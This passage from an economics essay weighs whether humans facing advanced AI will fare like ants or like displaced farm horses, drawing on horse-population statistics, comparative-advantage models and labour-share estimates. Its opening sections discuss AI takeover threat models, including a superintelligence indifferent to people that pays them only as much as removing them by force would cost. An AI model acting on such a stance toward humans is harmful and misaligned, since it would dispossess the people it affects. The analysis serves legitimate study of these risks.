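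Law might provide that trust. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems legal personhood, including ownership of the hardware they run on and of their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. AI systems would have reason to keep to this contract because it would protect them from one another as well as from humans. But the system of law they want need not include people, just as human property law protects householders from their neighbours but does not protect the ants in the kitchen. Mohseni adds that legal rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules.

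Even an AI that does not need humans could have a reason to cooperate with them if it fears retaliation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that peace is stable if each side sees that attacking could lead to its own destruction. In Mohseni's model, humans facing a fully independent AI can keep their old standard of living if they could destroy a large enough fraction of its output. When *s* is 20, that fraction is again more than 5%. As the AI's output grows, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of it, so this protection also weakens unless humans can do increasing damage.

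### Paying the weaker party to leave

The simplest bargain in Grace's essay requires the weaker party only to get out of the way, which even someone who is no use as a worker can do. She writes that people would gain a lot from being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you". To offer people the same bargain, an AI would only have to tell them where to go, by when, and what would happen if they stayed, and today's systems could already do that in most languages.

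Monkeys can trade with people without having language. At a temple in Bali, macaques snatch glasses and phones from tourists and give them back in exchange for food. Tourists agree to this because the monkeys are holding something valuable that is hard to take back by force. Grabbing a phone could mean a bite or a broken screen.

A householder who would otherwise spend $10 on poison for the ants in a kitchen might offer them a dollar's worth of honey to leave, and both sides would gain. But if the price of poison fell to ten cents, the householder would no longer offer the honey. Similarly, an AI indifferent to people would pay them no more than it would cost to remove them by force, and for a superintelligence that cost might be very small.

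The ants also need somewhere to go. They can live in the garden, but people would have nowhere to go if an AI's project took up the whole planet. Even if people could move, the AI might later want the new place too, and could again offer as little as it could get away with.

Whether the ants have gained depends on what they are compared with. Mohseni distinguishes how a party would fare if talks failed from how it would have fared if the two sides had never met. Bargaining guarantees only that a party does at least as well as if talks had failed. Ants that take the honey do better than poisoned ants, but they may still do worse than ants that never met a householder. People who gave up their homes on such terms would survive, unlike Hawking's ants, but they could be much worse off than before the AI arrived.

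## Horses: why demand for their work grew and then collapsed

People depended on horses' work for thousands of years, and industrial machinery at first increased demand for it. In the United States, demand kept growing until about the First World War. Over the next four decades, engines took over nearly all the work, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 88%.

The horse comparison has three parties, one more than the ant comparison. Farmers were the stronger party, horses were the weaker one, and tractors could do the horses' work. AI corresponds to the tractor. The farmer could correspond to either human employers or AI systems that run their own businesses, so the argument about jobs doesn't depend on AI taking control.

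### Where the comparison comes from

Most writers credit the comparison between workers and horses to the economist Wassily Leontief, but others used it before his best-known statements of it. In a 1965 lecture, published by Chicago Booth as *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, the economist Yale Brozen argued against the fear that computers would make people as obsolete as tractors and cars had made horses. He pointed out that the number of Americans with jobs had grown from 63 million to 71 million since 1955.

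Sources disagree about when Leontief first made the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, cite a 1952 article, although the sentences they quote from it don't mention horses. Other sources give 1966 or cite his 1982 Scientific American article, *The Distribution of Work and Income*. The long extracts from the 1982 article in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) mention horses only as a team on an Iowa farm fifty years earlier. In those extracts, Leontief warns about Adam and Eve back in Paradise, where goods come without work but everyone starves because nobody earns a wage.

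Leontief made the comparison explicitly in 1979 and 1983. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses horses to criticise the standard measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers or hours. During the switch to tractors, output per horse would have soared, because the same harvest was divided by fewer and fewer horses. Meanwhile, horses were becoming a worse buy for farmers because tractors were improving. So rising output per worker does not prove that employers need workers more.

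Leontief made the argument most fully in his chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle but still needed people to control them, so human minds became more valuable and wages rose. Computers were now replacing mental work too. He compared economists' assumption that displaced workers must find jobs in another industry to assuming that horses would find other work after losing farming and transport. Lower wages would only postpone the loss, just as feeding horses less might have delayed their replacement by tractors, because tractors could keep improving while a working horse's feed could be cut only so far. Leontief expected a different outcome for people mainly because they can vote.

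In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that England had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, he argued, but it was too low to pay for their feed. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes carriages and ploughs as complements to horses, because they made horses more productive, and cars and tractors as substitutes.

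In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) respond to economists who dismiss fears of automation as the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. They suggest that someone in the early 1900s could have pointed to decades of growing demand for horses and dismissed fears that machines would replace them as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", but would soon have been proved wrong.

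Leontief's forecast of steadily rising unemployment has not come true so far. The US unemployment rate was above 10% when his 1982 article appeared, and Conversable Economist points out that it has since been at 5.5% or lower for several long periods. This is good evidence that computers have not yet displaced people the way tractors displaced horses. It is weaker evidence about future machines, because demand for horses' work held up just as well until engines could do the rest of it.

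### How canals and railways made work for horses

A horse can tow about fifty times as much in a canal boat as it can pull in a cart. When canal building expanded rapidly in England in the mid-eighteenth century, cheaper transport attracted more cargo. Without that increase, transport would have needed far fewer horses, as some people had expected.

Traffic on a route had to grow as much as each horse's output, here fiftyfold, to keep the number of horses the same. If canals cut the price of transport to a quarter and traffic grew to sixteen times its old level, the route would need only about a third as many horses. So canals may well have reduced the number of horses on their own routes. They could still have increased the total number of horses, because carts had to carry goods to and from the wharves, and growing industries needed horses for other work.

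Steam railways put some horses out of work almost at once. In early 1830, before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, 29 coaches a day ran between the two cities, and by 1833 only one did. But trains stopped at stations, so horses were still needed for the rest of the journey.

Suppose horses pull wagons carrying 100 tons of goods a day between two towns 30 miles apart. They do 3,000 ton-miles of work a day, where a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile. A railway then takes over the long journey and leaves horses with two miles of carting at each end, or 4 ton-miles for every ton. If traffic stayed at 100 tons a day, horses would have 400 ton-miles of work. If the cheaper service attracted 1,000 tons a day, they would have 4,000, a third more than before the railway.

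In England, the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways were replacing stagecoaches and the telegraph was replacing the Pony Express. Technology also made horses cheaper to keep. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a paper for the Business History Conference, argues that higher farm output and cheaper housing and feed let people support record numbers of them. New York City had 120,000 horses in 1908, according to a writer quoted in American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago*.

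Horses were still needed in this period because trains couldn't reach a shop door or plough a field. By making long journeys cheap, trains increased the demand for the short journeys that horses still made. Human workers can benefit from AI in the same way as long as it leaves some necessary part of the work to them.

### How engines closed the gaps

Machines could replace horses quickly where the horses had a single task. US census figures show that animals still pulled the cars on about 70% of street railway track in 1890. By 1902 the share had fallen to about 1%, because electric trams did the whole job.

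Farm work was harder to take over because it consists of many tasks. *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, describes how the tractor slowly became able to do them as its design improved. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive other machinery with a belt, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing plants. The Farmall of 1924 could, and it could also send power directly to the implement it towed. Rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling and let farmers drive them between distant fields. Better filters lengthened the engine's life, and hydraulic hitches made implements easier to control.

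For many years a farm with a tractor still needed horses. The tractor maker International Harvester told customers in 1915 that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. That year the magazine *Prairie Farmer* promised that tractors would take over the heaviest work and leave horses in better condition. These claims fairly described what tractors could do in 1915, but they were poor forecasts because the tractors' limits were not permanent.

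Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Another 19% had both, and only 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules.

One reason for the delay is that a tractor costs money even when idle, so it pays best on a large farm. Suppose owning one costs $300 a year and running it costs $1 an acre, while horses cost $3 an acre. The tractor is cheaper on any farm larger than 150 acres. If better manufacturing cuts the cost of owning it to $200, the threshold falls to 100 acres, and farms between 100 and 150 acres have a reason to switch. Steady improvement in the tractor will then lead to gradual adoption if farms vary a lot in size, and to a rush if most are about the same size.

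Few of the displaced animals went to slaughter at first. Olmstead and Rhode report that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940, while federally inspected meat plants slaughtered 19,000, or 6% of that number. Many farmers were attached to their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. The share slaughtered rose in the late 1940s and early 1950s but never reached half. Much of the decline must have come from animals dying of other causes while farmers bred too few to replace them.

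### How many horses disappeared, and how fast

Published figures for the peak US horse population range from about 20 million to more than 27 million, mainly because they count different animals. In the US Department of Agriculture's yearly estimates for farms, the number of horses peaked at 21.4 million in 1915. Farmers were still adding mules, so the combined number of horses and mules peaked later, at 26.7 million in 1918. The 1910 census also counted animals off farms, including in cities, for a total of about 27.5 million.

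The department's estimates for farms give the most consistent picture of the decline:

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Fall since 1918 | Tractors (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 | – | 0.1 |
| 1920 | 25.7 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 28% | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 46% | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 88% | 4.7 |

Fortune's *The Machine and the Farm* (1948) reported that American farmers had about ten million horses and mules and more than three million tractors, which fits this series. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figure of three million animals in 1960 also fits. Bostrom gives 26 million in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The first figure is right if it includes mules, but the second is too low, since farms still had more than four million horses and mules in 1955.

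In a December 2025 essay, Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that engines improved steadily for two centuries and that horses were unaffected for most of that time. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. He concluded that a machine that improves steadily can suddenly match whatever it replaces.

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950, not by 90%. By 1950 it was 71% below its 1918 peak, and it took more than forty years to fall 90% from that peak.

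The decline was also fairly gradual. Farms lost 6.6 million animals in the 1920s, 4.6 million in the 1930s, 6.7 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s. The Depression probably contributed to the slower decline in the 1930s by leaving farmers with little money for tractors. The yearly percentage loss rose from about 3% in the 1920s to 6% in the 1940s and 9% in the 1950s, largely because farms were losing a similar number of animals from a much smaller population.

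Jones's idea works better for single tasks. If a machine's cost falls steadily while a horse's stays about the same, the machine eventually becomes cheaper, and everyone in the same situation has a reason to switch at about that time. The coaches between Liverpool and Manchester disappeared within a few years, as did the horse trams. The total number of horses fell slowly because machines became cheaper than horses at different times for different tasks and farms.

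Human jobs could follow either pattern. Jones says he and his colleagues used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Six months after the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them, 80% of the questions he used to get had gone, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. As with canals and railways, a cheaper service had attracted far more demand. But Claude could meet the extra demand as well as the original demand, so the growth created no extra work of this kind for Jones.

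AI can also spread faster than tractors did. A factory had to build each tractor and a farmer had to buy it, while a company with enough computing power can start another copy of an AI model in minutes. But answering questions was only part of Jones's job, and most jobs combine tasks that AI will learn to do at different times.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Many economists answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *Is This Time Different?*, call it nonsensical to predict that robots will have a comparative advantage over humans in every activity. They conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks even when robots are much more capable.

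The first part is true by definition, because a party with a comparative advantage in one task must have a comparative disadvantage in another. The question is whether a worker can always earn a living from a comparative advantage.

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both tasks. But it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for every acre it ploughs, and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who has one of each must plough 3 acres a day and can hire out any remaining time for haulage:

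| Plan for the day | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor does everything | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor ploughs, horse hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Horse ploughs 1 acre, tractor does the rest | 3 | 30 |

The last plan is the best use of the horse. It frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles than it could if there were no horse. If *p* is the price of hauling one ton a mile and *u* is the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer gains by keeping the horse only if

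10*p* > *u*

A horse that costs $1 a day to keep and hauls 10 ton-miles a day earns $2 a day when haulage is priced at 20 cents a ton-mile, so the farmer keeps it. If trucks and tractors bring the price down to 8 cents, the horse earns 80 cents a day, and the farmer is better off without it even though its comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed.

The price of haulage is likely to fall because people can build more tractors. A horse ploughs a fifth as much in a day as a tractor, so a day of its work saves a fifth of a day of tractor time. If anyone can hire a tractor for *c* dollars a day, nobody will pay more than *c*/5 for a day of the horse's ploughing. When the price of hiring a tractor falls from $10 a day to $4, the most that anyone will pay for the horse's work falls from $2 a day to 80 cents.

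Comparative advantage is therefore more reassuring when machines are scarce. If AI systems and the computers they need were in short supply, employers might pay people well for work that freed AI to do something more valuable. But if employers could cheaply add more AI, they would pay people no more than AI would cost for the same work, and that might not cover food and rent.

Brad DeLong, another economist, wished that Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth had discussed "peak horse". In *What would “peak human” look like?*, DeLong (2015) replaces "workers" with "horses" in their prediction that most workers will still have useful tasks. The result would have sounded just as sensible a century ago. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth do accept that governments may have to supplement some people's wages. That makes their position more defensible, but they also concede by it that useful work may not pay enough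 to live on.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) raises the same problem about trade with a superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both and needs 26 hours of labour working alone, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, the countries need only 25 and 45 hours. Both gain, but the example leaves out the cost of keeping the workers alive. It assumes that "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". Yudkowsky says that horses could be sent to the glue factory because their work did not always pay for their hay.

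Given the slaughter figures, his reference to the glue factory exaggerates how many horses were killed, but his economic point is correct. A farmer who lets an old horse die in the pasture and doesn't replace it has made the same judgement about what a horse's work is worth.

The cost of keeping a horse also includes what its owner could otherwise do with the resources it uses. Around the peak, horses and mules ate the produce of roughly a quarter of American cropland. A farmer who replaced them could grow food for sale on that land, so a horse was worth keeping only if its work earned more than the food would. The sunlight and land that people need could likewise be worth more to a superintelligence than anything people could produce with them.

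The economist David Ricardo, who developed the theory of comparative advantage, did not think it protected workers from machines. *Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs* describes how he first believed that labour-saving machinery would benefit all classes after a period of adjustment, but later wrote that replacing human labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to labourers.

### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

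A worker whose pay falls can still be better off if prices fall further. Automation makes goods cheaper, so some economists expect that even low wages will buy a decent living. DeLong points out that the same reasoning should have applied to horses' oats, apples and grooming.

The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because every horse replaced by a tractor left more hay for the others. This differs from the cut in rations that Leontief described. A horse on smaller rations eventually becomes too weak to work, whereas cheaper hay lets the farmer feed it just as well for less.

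But feed is only part of a horse's upkeep. The farmer also has to pay for stabling, shoes and veterinary care, and spend time feeding, grooming and harnessing. Let *V* be the value of the horse's work for a day, *F* the cost of its feed and *N* all its other costs. Keeping it pays only if

*V* > *F* + *N*

Suppose *V* starts at $2 a day, *F* at 60 cents and *N* at 40 cents. The farmer makes a dollar a day from the horse. Then tractors improve until the horse's work is worth 60 cents, while feed falls by half to 30 cents. Upkeep is now 70 cents, so the farmer loses 10 cents a day. If the horse's work were worth less than 40 cents, the farmer would lose money even if feed were free.

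Cheap feed slowed the decline by lowering the cost of farming with horses, so a tractor had to be better or cheaper before a farmer would switch. The falling price of horses had a similar effect. A farmer who already owned a healthy horse would gain little by selling it, so it made sense to keep the horse as long as its work covered its running costs. But breeding a replacement meant paying to raise a foal for several years before it could do a full day's work, so farmers had reason to stop breeding well before they gave up their existing horses.

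People could fare better than horses did because AI might make more than their food cheaper. Tractors didn't lower vets' fees, but AI could lower the cost of medical advice, building work and most other things people buy. But AI and people both need land and electricity. If businesses bid up the prices of these to run more AI, housing and heating could become more expensive even as manufactured goods get cheaper.

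Workers' wages also depend on the equipment they use, and investors may prefer to spend their money on machines that need no worker. A simple model shows how this could push wages down. Suppose people with equipment produce *A*<sub>h</sub>*K*<sup>1/3</sup>*L*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *L* is the number of workers, *K* is their equipment and *A*<sub>h</sub> measures how good the technology for assisting people is. Fully automated production yields *A*<sub>r</sub> for each unit of equipment. Investors move equipment to wherever the last unit produces more, until both uses give the same return. The wage is then proportional to

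*A*<sub>h</sub><sup>3/2</sup> / *A*<sub>r</sub><sup>1/2</sup>

Better tools for people raise wages, and better automation lowers them by drawing equipment away from people. To keep wages steady, the tools (*A*<sub>h</sub>) have to improve a third as fast as automation (*A*<sub>r</sub>). If automation improved by 10% a year and the tools by only 2%, wages would fall by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years. If the tools improved by 4% instead, wages would rise. In the model, people and automated systems make the same product, which is the assumption most favourable to the horse comparison.

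Total output grows in either case. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) estimates that farm mechanisation raised US output by more than 8%, with 1954 as the base year. The country could easily have afforded to keep its old working horses on some of that gain. But horses owned none of it, and farmers had no commercial reason to spend it on them.

### Whether horses ever traded

Comparative advantage also may not have failed in the case of horses, because Ricardo's theory is about parties who can refuse to trade. Both gain because each accepts only a deal that leaves it at least as well off as it would be on its own. Horses could not refuse to work. The farmer decided what they did, took everything they produced, and could sell or kill them when they were no longer profitable.

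If a dictator ruled both Freedonia and Sylvania, the most efficient plan would still be for the Sylvanians to make hot dogs. But the dictator could take all the hot dogs, so the Sylvanians might gain nothing. Comparative advantage explains how an owner can best use two workers, but it doesn't imply that the owner should keep both or feed them well.

The horse's decline is therefore consistent with Ricardo's theory, but it shows that having a comparative advantage in something doesn't guarantee being able to live on it. For a comparative advantage to guarantee people a living, they must be able to turn down a bad offer and support themselves without the AI. Displaced workers who kept enough land and equipment could go on producing for one another much as they do now, however cheaply AI worked for everyone else.

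## Horses: what human workers have that horses lacked

People use the horse analogy to conclude that human work will lose its value and that the human population will shrink, as the horse population did. They often treat these two conclusions as one.

The number of horses fell soon after they lost their work, because farmers had bred and fed most of them only for that work. A horse had no savings, land or pension, and it didn't decide how many foals to have. Anyone who argues that people would also disappear after losing their jobs must also assume that people have no claim on resources except through their work or the goodwill of whoever is stronger.

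About half of all Americans, counting children and retired people, have no job and live on savings, rents, pensions, benefits and their families' earnings. A person's right to food therefore need not depend on their own output. Much of this money comes from other people's work, however, so it doesn't prove that a whole society could live without jobs. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, in a passage reprinted by the World Economic Forum (2015), imagine an economy in which only those who want to work do so.

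A few horses have something like a claim of their own. Since 1971, a federal law has protected wild horses on some public land in the American West, where they live without working for anyone. But the horses can't enforce that law, so their claim depends on human goodwill, and the government regularly removes thousands of them to keep the herds small.

### People can do more than one job

The economist John Horton argues in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse* that horses fared badly because they were so specialised. Their one job was to push or pull things, and engines did it better. Most low-paid human jobs now mix physical, mental and emotional skills. A truck driver may also take stock, operate a forklift, make minor repairs and deal with customers, so a self-driving truck replaces only part of the driver's work.

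Drivers who did lose their jobs could move to other occupations. Horton listed large US occupations by hourly pay and found many that paid about as much as light truck driving, at $16.38, including school bus driving at $14.70, construction labour at $17.57 and maintenance work at $18.73. If displaced drivers spread across these occupations, they would hardly lower wages in any of them. Horton likens accountants, rather than drivers, to horses, because accountants earned $36.19 and most jobs with similar pay, such as nursing, would have required long retraining.

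More recent estimates make changing jobs look harder. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. It expects the economy to have enough new jobs, but only about one in seven of these workers could move into one with little or no retraining. Credentials are a large part of the problem, since about 85% of the growing jobs require them. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is among the lowest-paid two-fifths of workers, whom Horton expected to move most easily.

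RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses* raises the more basic objection that adaptable workers still need jobs to move into. RethinkX, which forecasts the effects of new technology, expects there to be no work left that machines can't do.

Horses had changed jobs several times. The historian Matthew Lowenstein says that for three or four thousand years people used them mostly for war. They became the main draught animal on farms during the Middle Ages, and later worked in industry. But all these jobs used the horse's strength or speed, and once engines could supply both almost anywhere, horses had nothing else to offer. Human abilities are much more varied, so machines have to match many more of them before people are in the same position. That variety would not protect people from a machine that had all of their abilities.

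### Tools that horses could not use

Tabarrok argues that humans and AI, unlike horses and engines, are imperfect substitutes. A perfect substitute replaces workers at the same rate in every task. If AI were one, a system that did the work of ten software engineers would also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Engines, in Tabarrok's view, were about a hundred times better than horses at everything. AI is much further ahead of people in some tasks than in others, so people can specialise where its lead is smallest.

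Horses declined even though engines were never perfect substitutes for them in this strict sense, since early tractors could plough but not weed between rows. Such a machine can still make a worker too expensive to keep, as long as it does each task for less than the worker would have to charge to cover upkeep.

Tabarrok accepts that specialising might not keep wages up, because the goods people make could become so plentiful that their prices collapse. He relies more on the argument that people can use new tools, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Food is far cheaper than it was a century ago, yet farmers still earn a living because tractors let each of them produce much more. He also expects AI to attract investment in equipment that makes human workers more productive.

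Whether it does depends on what else investors could buy. In the simple wage model described earlier, wages hold steady only if the technology for assisting people (*A*<sub>h</sub>) improves at least a third as fast as automation (*A*<sub>r</sub>). The equipment behind each worker is proportional to

(*A*<sub>h</sub> / *A*<sub>r</sub>)<sup>3/2</sup>

If automation improves by 10% a year and the technology for assisting people improves by only 2%, investors can earn more elsewhere, so the amount of equipment that assists people shrinks by about 11% a year and halves in roughly six years.

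In this model, the total amount of equipment in the economy does not affect wages. If people saved more, all the extra equipment would go into automated production, because giving more of it to workers would push its return below the return on automation. The model therefore implies that Tabarrok is right that better tools raise wages but wrong that more investment does.

People could earn more than this if they made something that machines didn't, because customers made richer by automation might pay more for it. Tabarrok himself worries about the opposite case, in which robots improve greatly while AI's reasoning stagnates. Such robots could replace many workers without making society much richer, so they would create little new demand for anyone's work.

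### Where the saved money goes

Human workers are also customers, which horses never were. When tractors made food cheaper, households spent the savings on goods and services that horses couldn't provide. People who save money because of AI can spend it on one another's work.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) builds his case in *You are not a horse* on this difference. He takes the horse outcome to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. For that to happen, he argues, no dollar spent on anything could reach a human worker at any point in the supply chain. The money spent on a cup of coffee, for example, pays the barista, the roaster, the truck driver, the farmer and whoever built the truck.

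Labour's share of all spending can be written as

*S* = *s*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *s* is the fraction of spending that goes to each kind of good and *h* is the fraction of its price that ends up with workers. Automating one industry lowers its *h*. But if its prices fall, customers have money left over, and *S* depends on where they spend it. They may buy so much more of the same product that the industry needs extra workers. Power looms cut the labour in each yard of cloth, yet employment in textiles grew for decades before it fell. Or they may spend the money in another industry with a higher *h*.

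Albrecht thinks the second route has protected workers so far. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on physical goods. Now about two-thirds goes on services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers. He cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such long-run shifts in spending to rising incomes and the rest to changes in prices. If that is right, people choose more services as they get richer, and will not necessarily switch to whatever AI makes cheap. He also reports an experiment in which exclusive ownership raised the value people placed on human-made art by 44%, but raised the value of AI-generated art by only 21%.

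He then supposes that AI takes over completely in 85% of the economy. The remaining 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery, skilled trades and live performance, in which human labour makes up at least 30% of the price. Labour's share of the whole is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5%. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is a bound only if both of his numbers are right, and he assumes them for the sake of argument. The labour share in the United States is now about 60%, so the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold for total pay to stay the same. Less favourable numbers require much more growth:

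| Spending on goods with human labour | Labour's share of their price | Labour share of all spending | Growth needed to keep total pay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 13-fold |
| 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 40-fold |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 100-fold |

Albrecht himself points out that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth more. But workers could share the horses' fate without the labour share falling to zero, since demand for horses never fell to zero either. People still pay for racing and riding. A drop in the labour share from 60% to 4.5% is a fall of 92%, slightly more than the decline in horses and mules on American farms between 1918 and 1960. Average earnings also don't guarantee each worker a living, because a few famous performers could earn most of the 4.5%.

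### Concerts, Coca-Cola and the shortage of time

Six weeks before Albrecht's essay appeared, the economist Philip Trammell had argued in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that the labour share will probably approach zero. He begins with the best case against his own view. Some goods, such as concerts, are "human-intrinsic", meaning that a human maker is part of what the buyer wants. Suppose a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* is

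10(1 − e<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>)

Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. As machine-made goods become plentiful, an additional one adds so little satisfaction that its price falls sharply. If each person has one unit of human services and two of machine-made goods, workers receive about 12% of spending. Their share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten. Even a mild preference for services performed by humans could therefore make labour's share rise as machine-made goods become more plentiful.

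Trammell doubts that this will happen, partly because machines will make new things as well as more of the existing ones. Original Coca-Cola's share of the US soda market fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, although its maker controls the supply and many people still like it. Competitors kept inventing other drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could likewise have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their extra income on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. AI could keep inventing new things for people to want, including better versions of itself.

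People's limited time is another obstacle, because an evening spent at a human concert can't be spent on anything else. If AI entertainment became good enough, people might skip the concert even if it were free. Trammell compares this to riding horses, which are so slow and bumpy that most people wouldn't go back to them at any price once the novelty wore off. He cites an argument that the same competition for time helps explain falling birth rates, because raising a child is about as enjoyable as ever while other uses of time keep improving. Humanity could shrink for that reason while growing richer, which did not happen to horses.

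Services provided by humans would also have to compete with other scarce things, such as beachfront land, and with spending that has no natural limit, such as military spending against a rival. US wages in arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of the economy. Mining accounts for 1.2%, so natural resources could just as easily absorb the money that people save.

Albrecht replies that new AI products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once, which is a fair objection to a labour share of exactly zero. But Trammell adds that a stable share below 5% would hardly change his main concerns, inequality and who has influence over the future. Albrecht's 4.5% is below that level, so both could be right.

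### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo's (2025) model in *We Won't be Missed* covers wages as well as shares. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of useful work, given enough compute (computing capacity). Some tasks need much more compute than others, so AI is not a perfect substitute for people in Tabarrok's sense, but it still puts a ceiling on wages. If an hour of a bookkeeper's work needs $12 of compute, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $12 an hour, just as no farmer would pay more for a horse than for the tractor time it saved.

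The ceiling doesn't fall to zero, because compute used for the bookkeeping can't be used for something else at the same time. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* relates this to the argument that a superintelligence might trade with humans even if they were like ants to it.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can grow without expanding. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and running supply chains, while supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. In his account, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. That would preserve familiar jobs, but their pay wouldn't keep rising, because employers would automate them too if wages reached the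 cost of the compute needed to do the work.

As compute grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. It can't exceed the share of total computing capacity, human and artificial, that human work represents. If machines had 99 times humanity's capacity, labour would receive at most 1% of income. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for one brain, or at most about 10<sup>28</sup> for eight billion people. A long-run estimate for machines is 10<sup>54</sup> operations per second.

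Even so, total wages in Restrepo's model are never lower than before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing what it used to. If that were worth more than what the group contributes to the AI economy, total output would rise when the group left. But a competitive economy already arranges work to make output as large as possible, so the group must contribute at least as much where it is. This result applies to workers as a whole, and people with a once-scarce skill can still suddenly lose most of their income when AI can do the last of their tasks.

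The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and if AI businesses want these too, workers might not be able to afford them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, though this would benefit landowners much more than renters.

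### What the labour market looked like in late 2026

Employers in the United States appear to be hiring fewer new workers while keeping most of the ones they have. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

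New graduates seem to have suffered most. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that among graduates in the fields most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Many farmers replaced horses in a similar way, keeping the animals they had but no longer breeding new ones. The resemblance is limited because graduates who aren't hired, unlike foals that were never bred, can look for other work. The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere suggest that such work still exists, as Horton and Albrecht would expect.

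AI may not have caused the whole gap. The researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain some of it. The gap is also less than 5% of white-collar jobs, which is small enough that several explanations could fit.

Radiologists are the usual example of a failed forecast. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that ten years earlier the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years or perhaps ten. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent each case is, explain the results and sign the reports.

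Radiologists are in a similar position to the horses that carted goods to railway stations, so strong demand for radiologists now doesn't guarantee demand later. Employment figures measure how much work AI has replaced so far, not whether it will learn the remaining tasks or whether people without work would have other means of support.

### Owning the machines and voting

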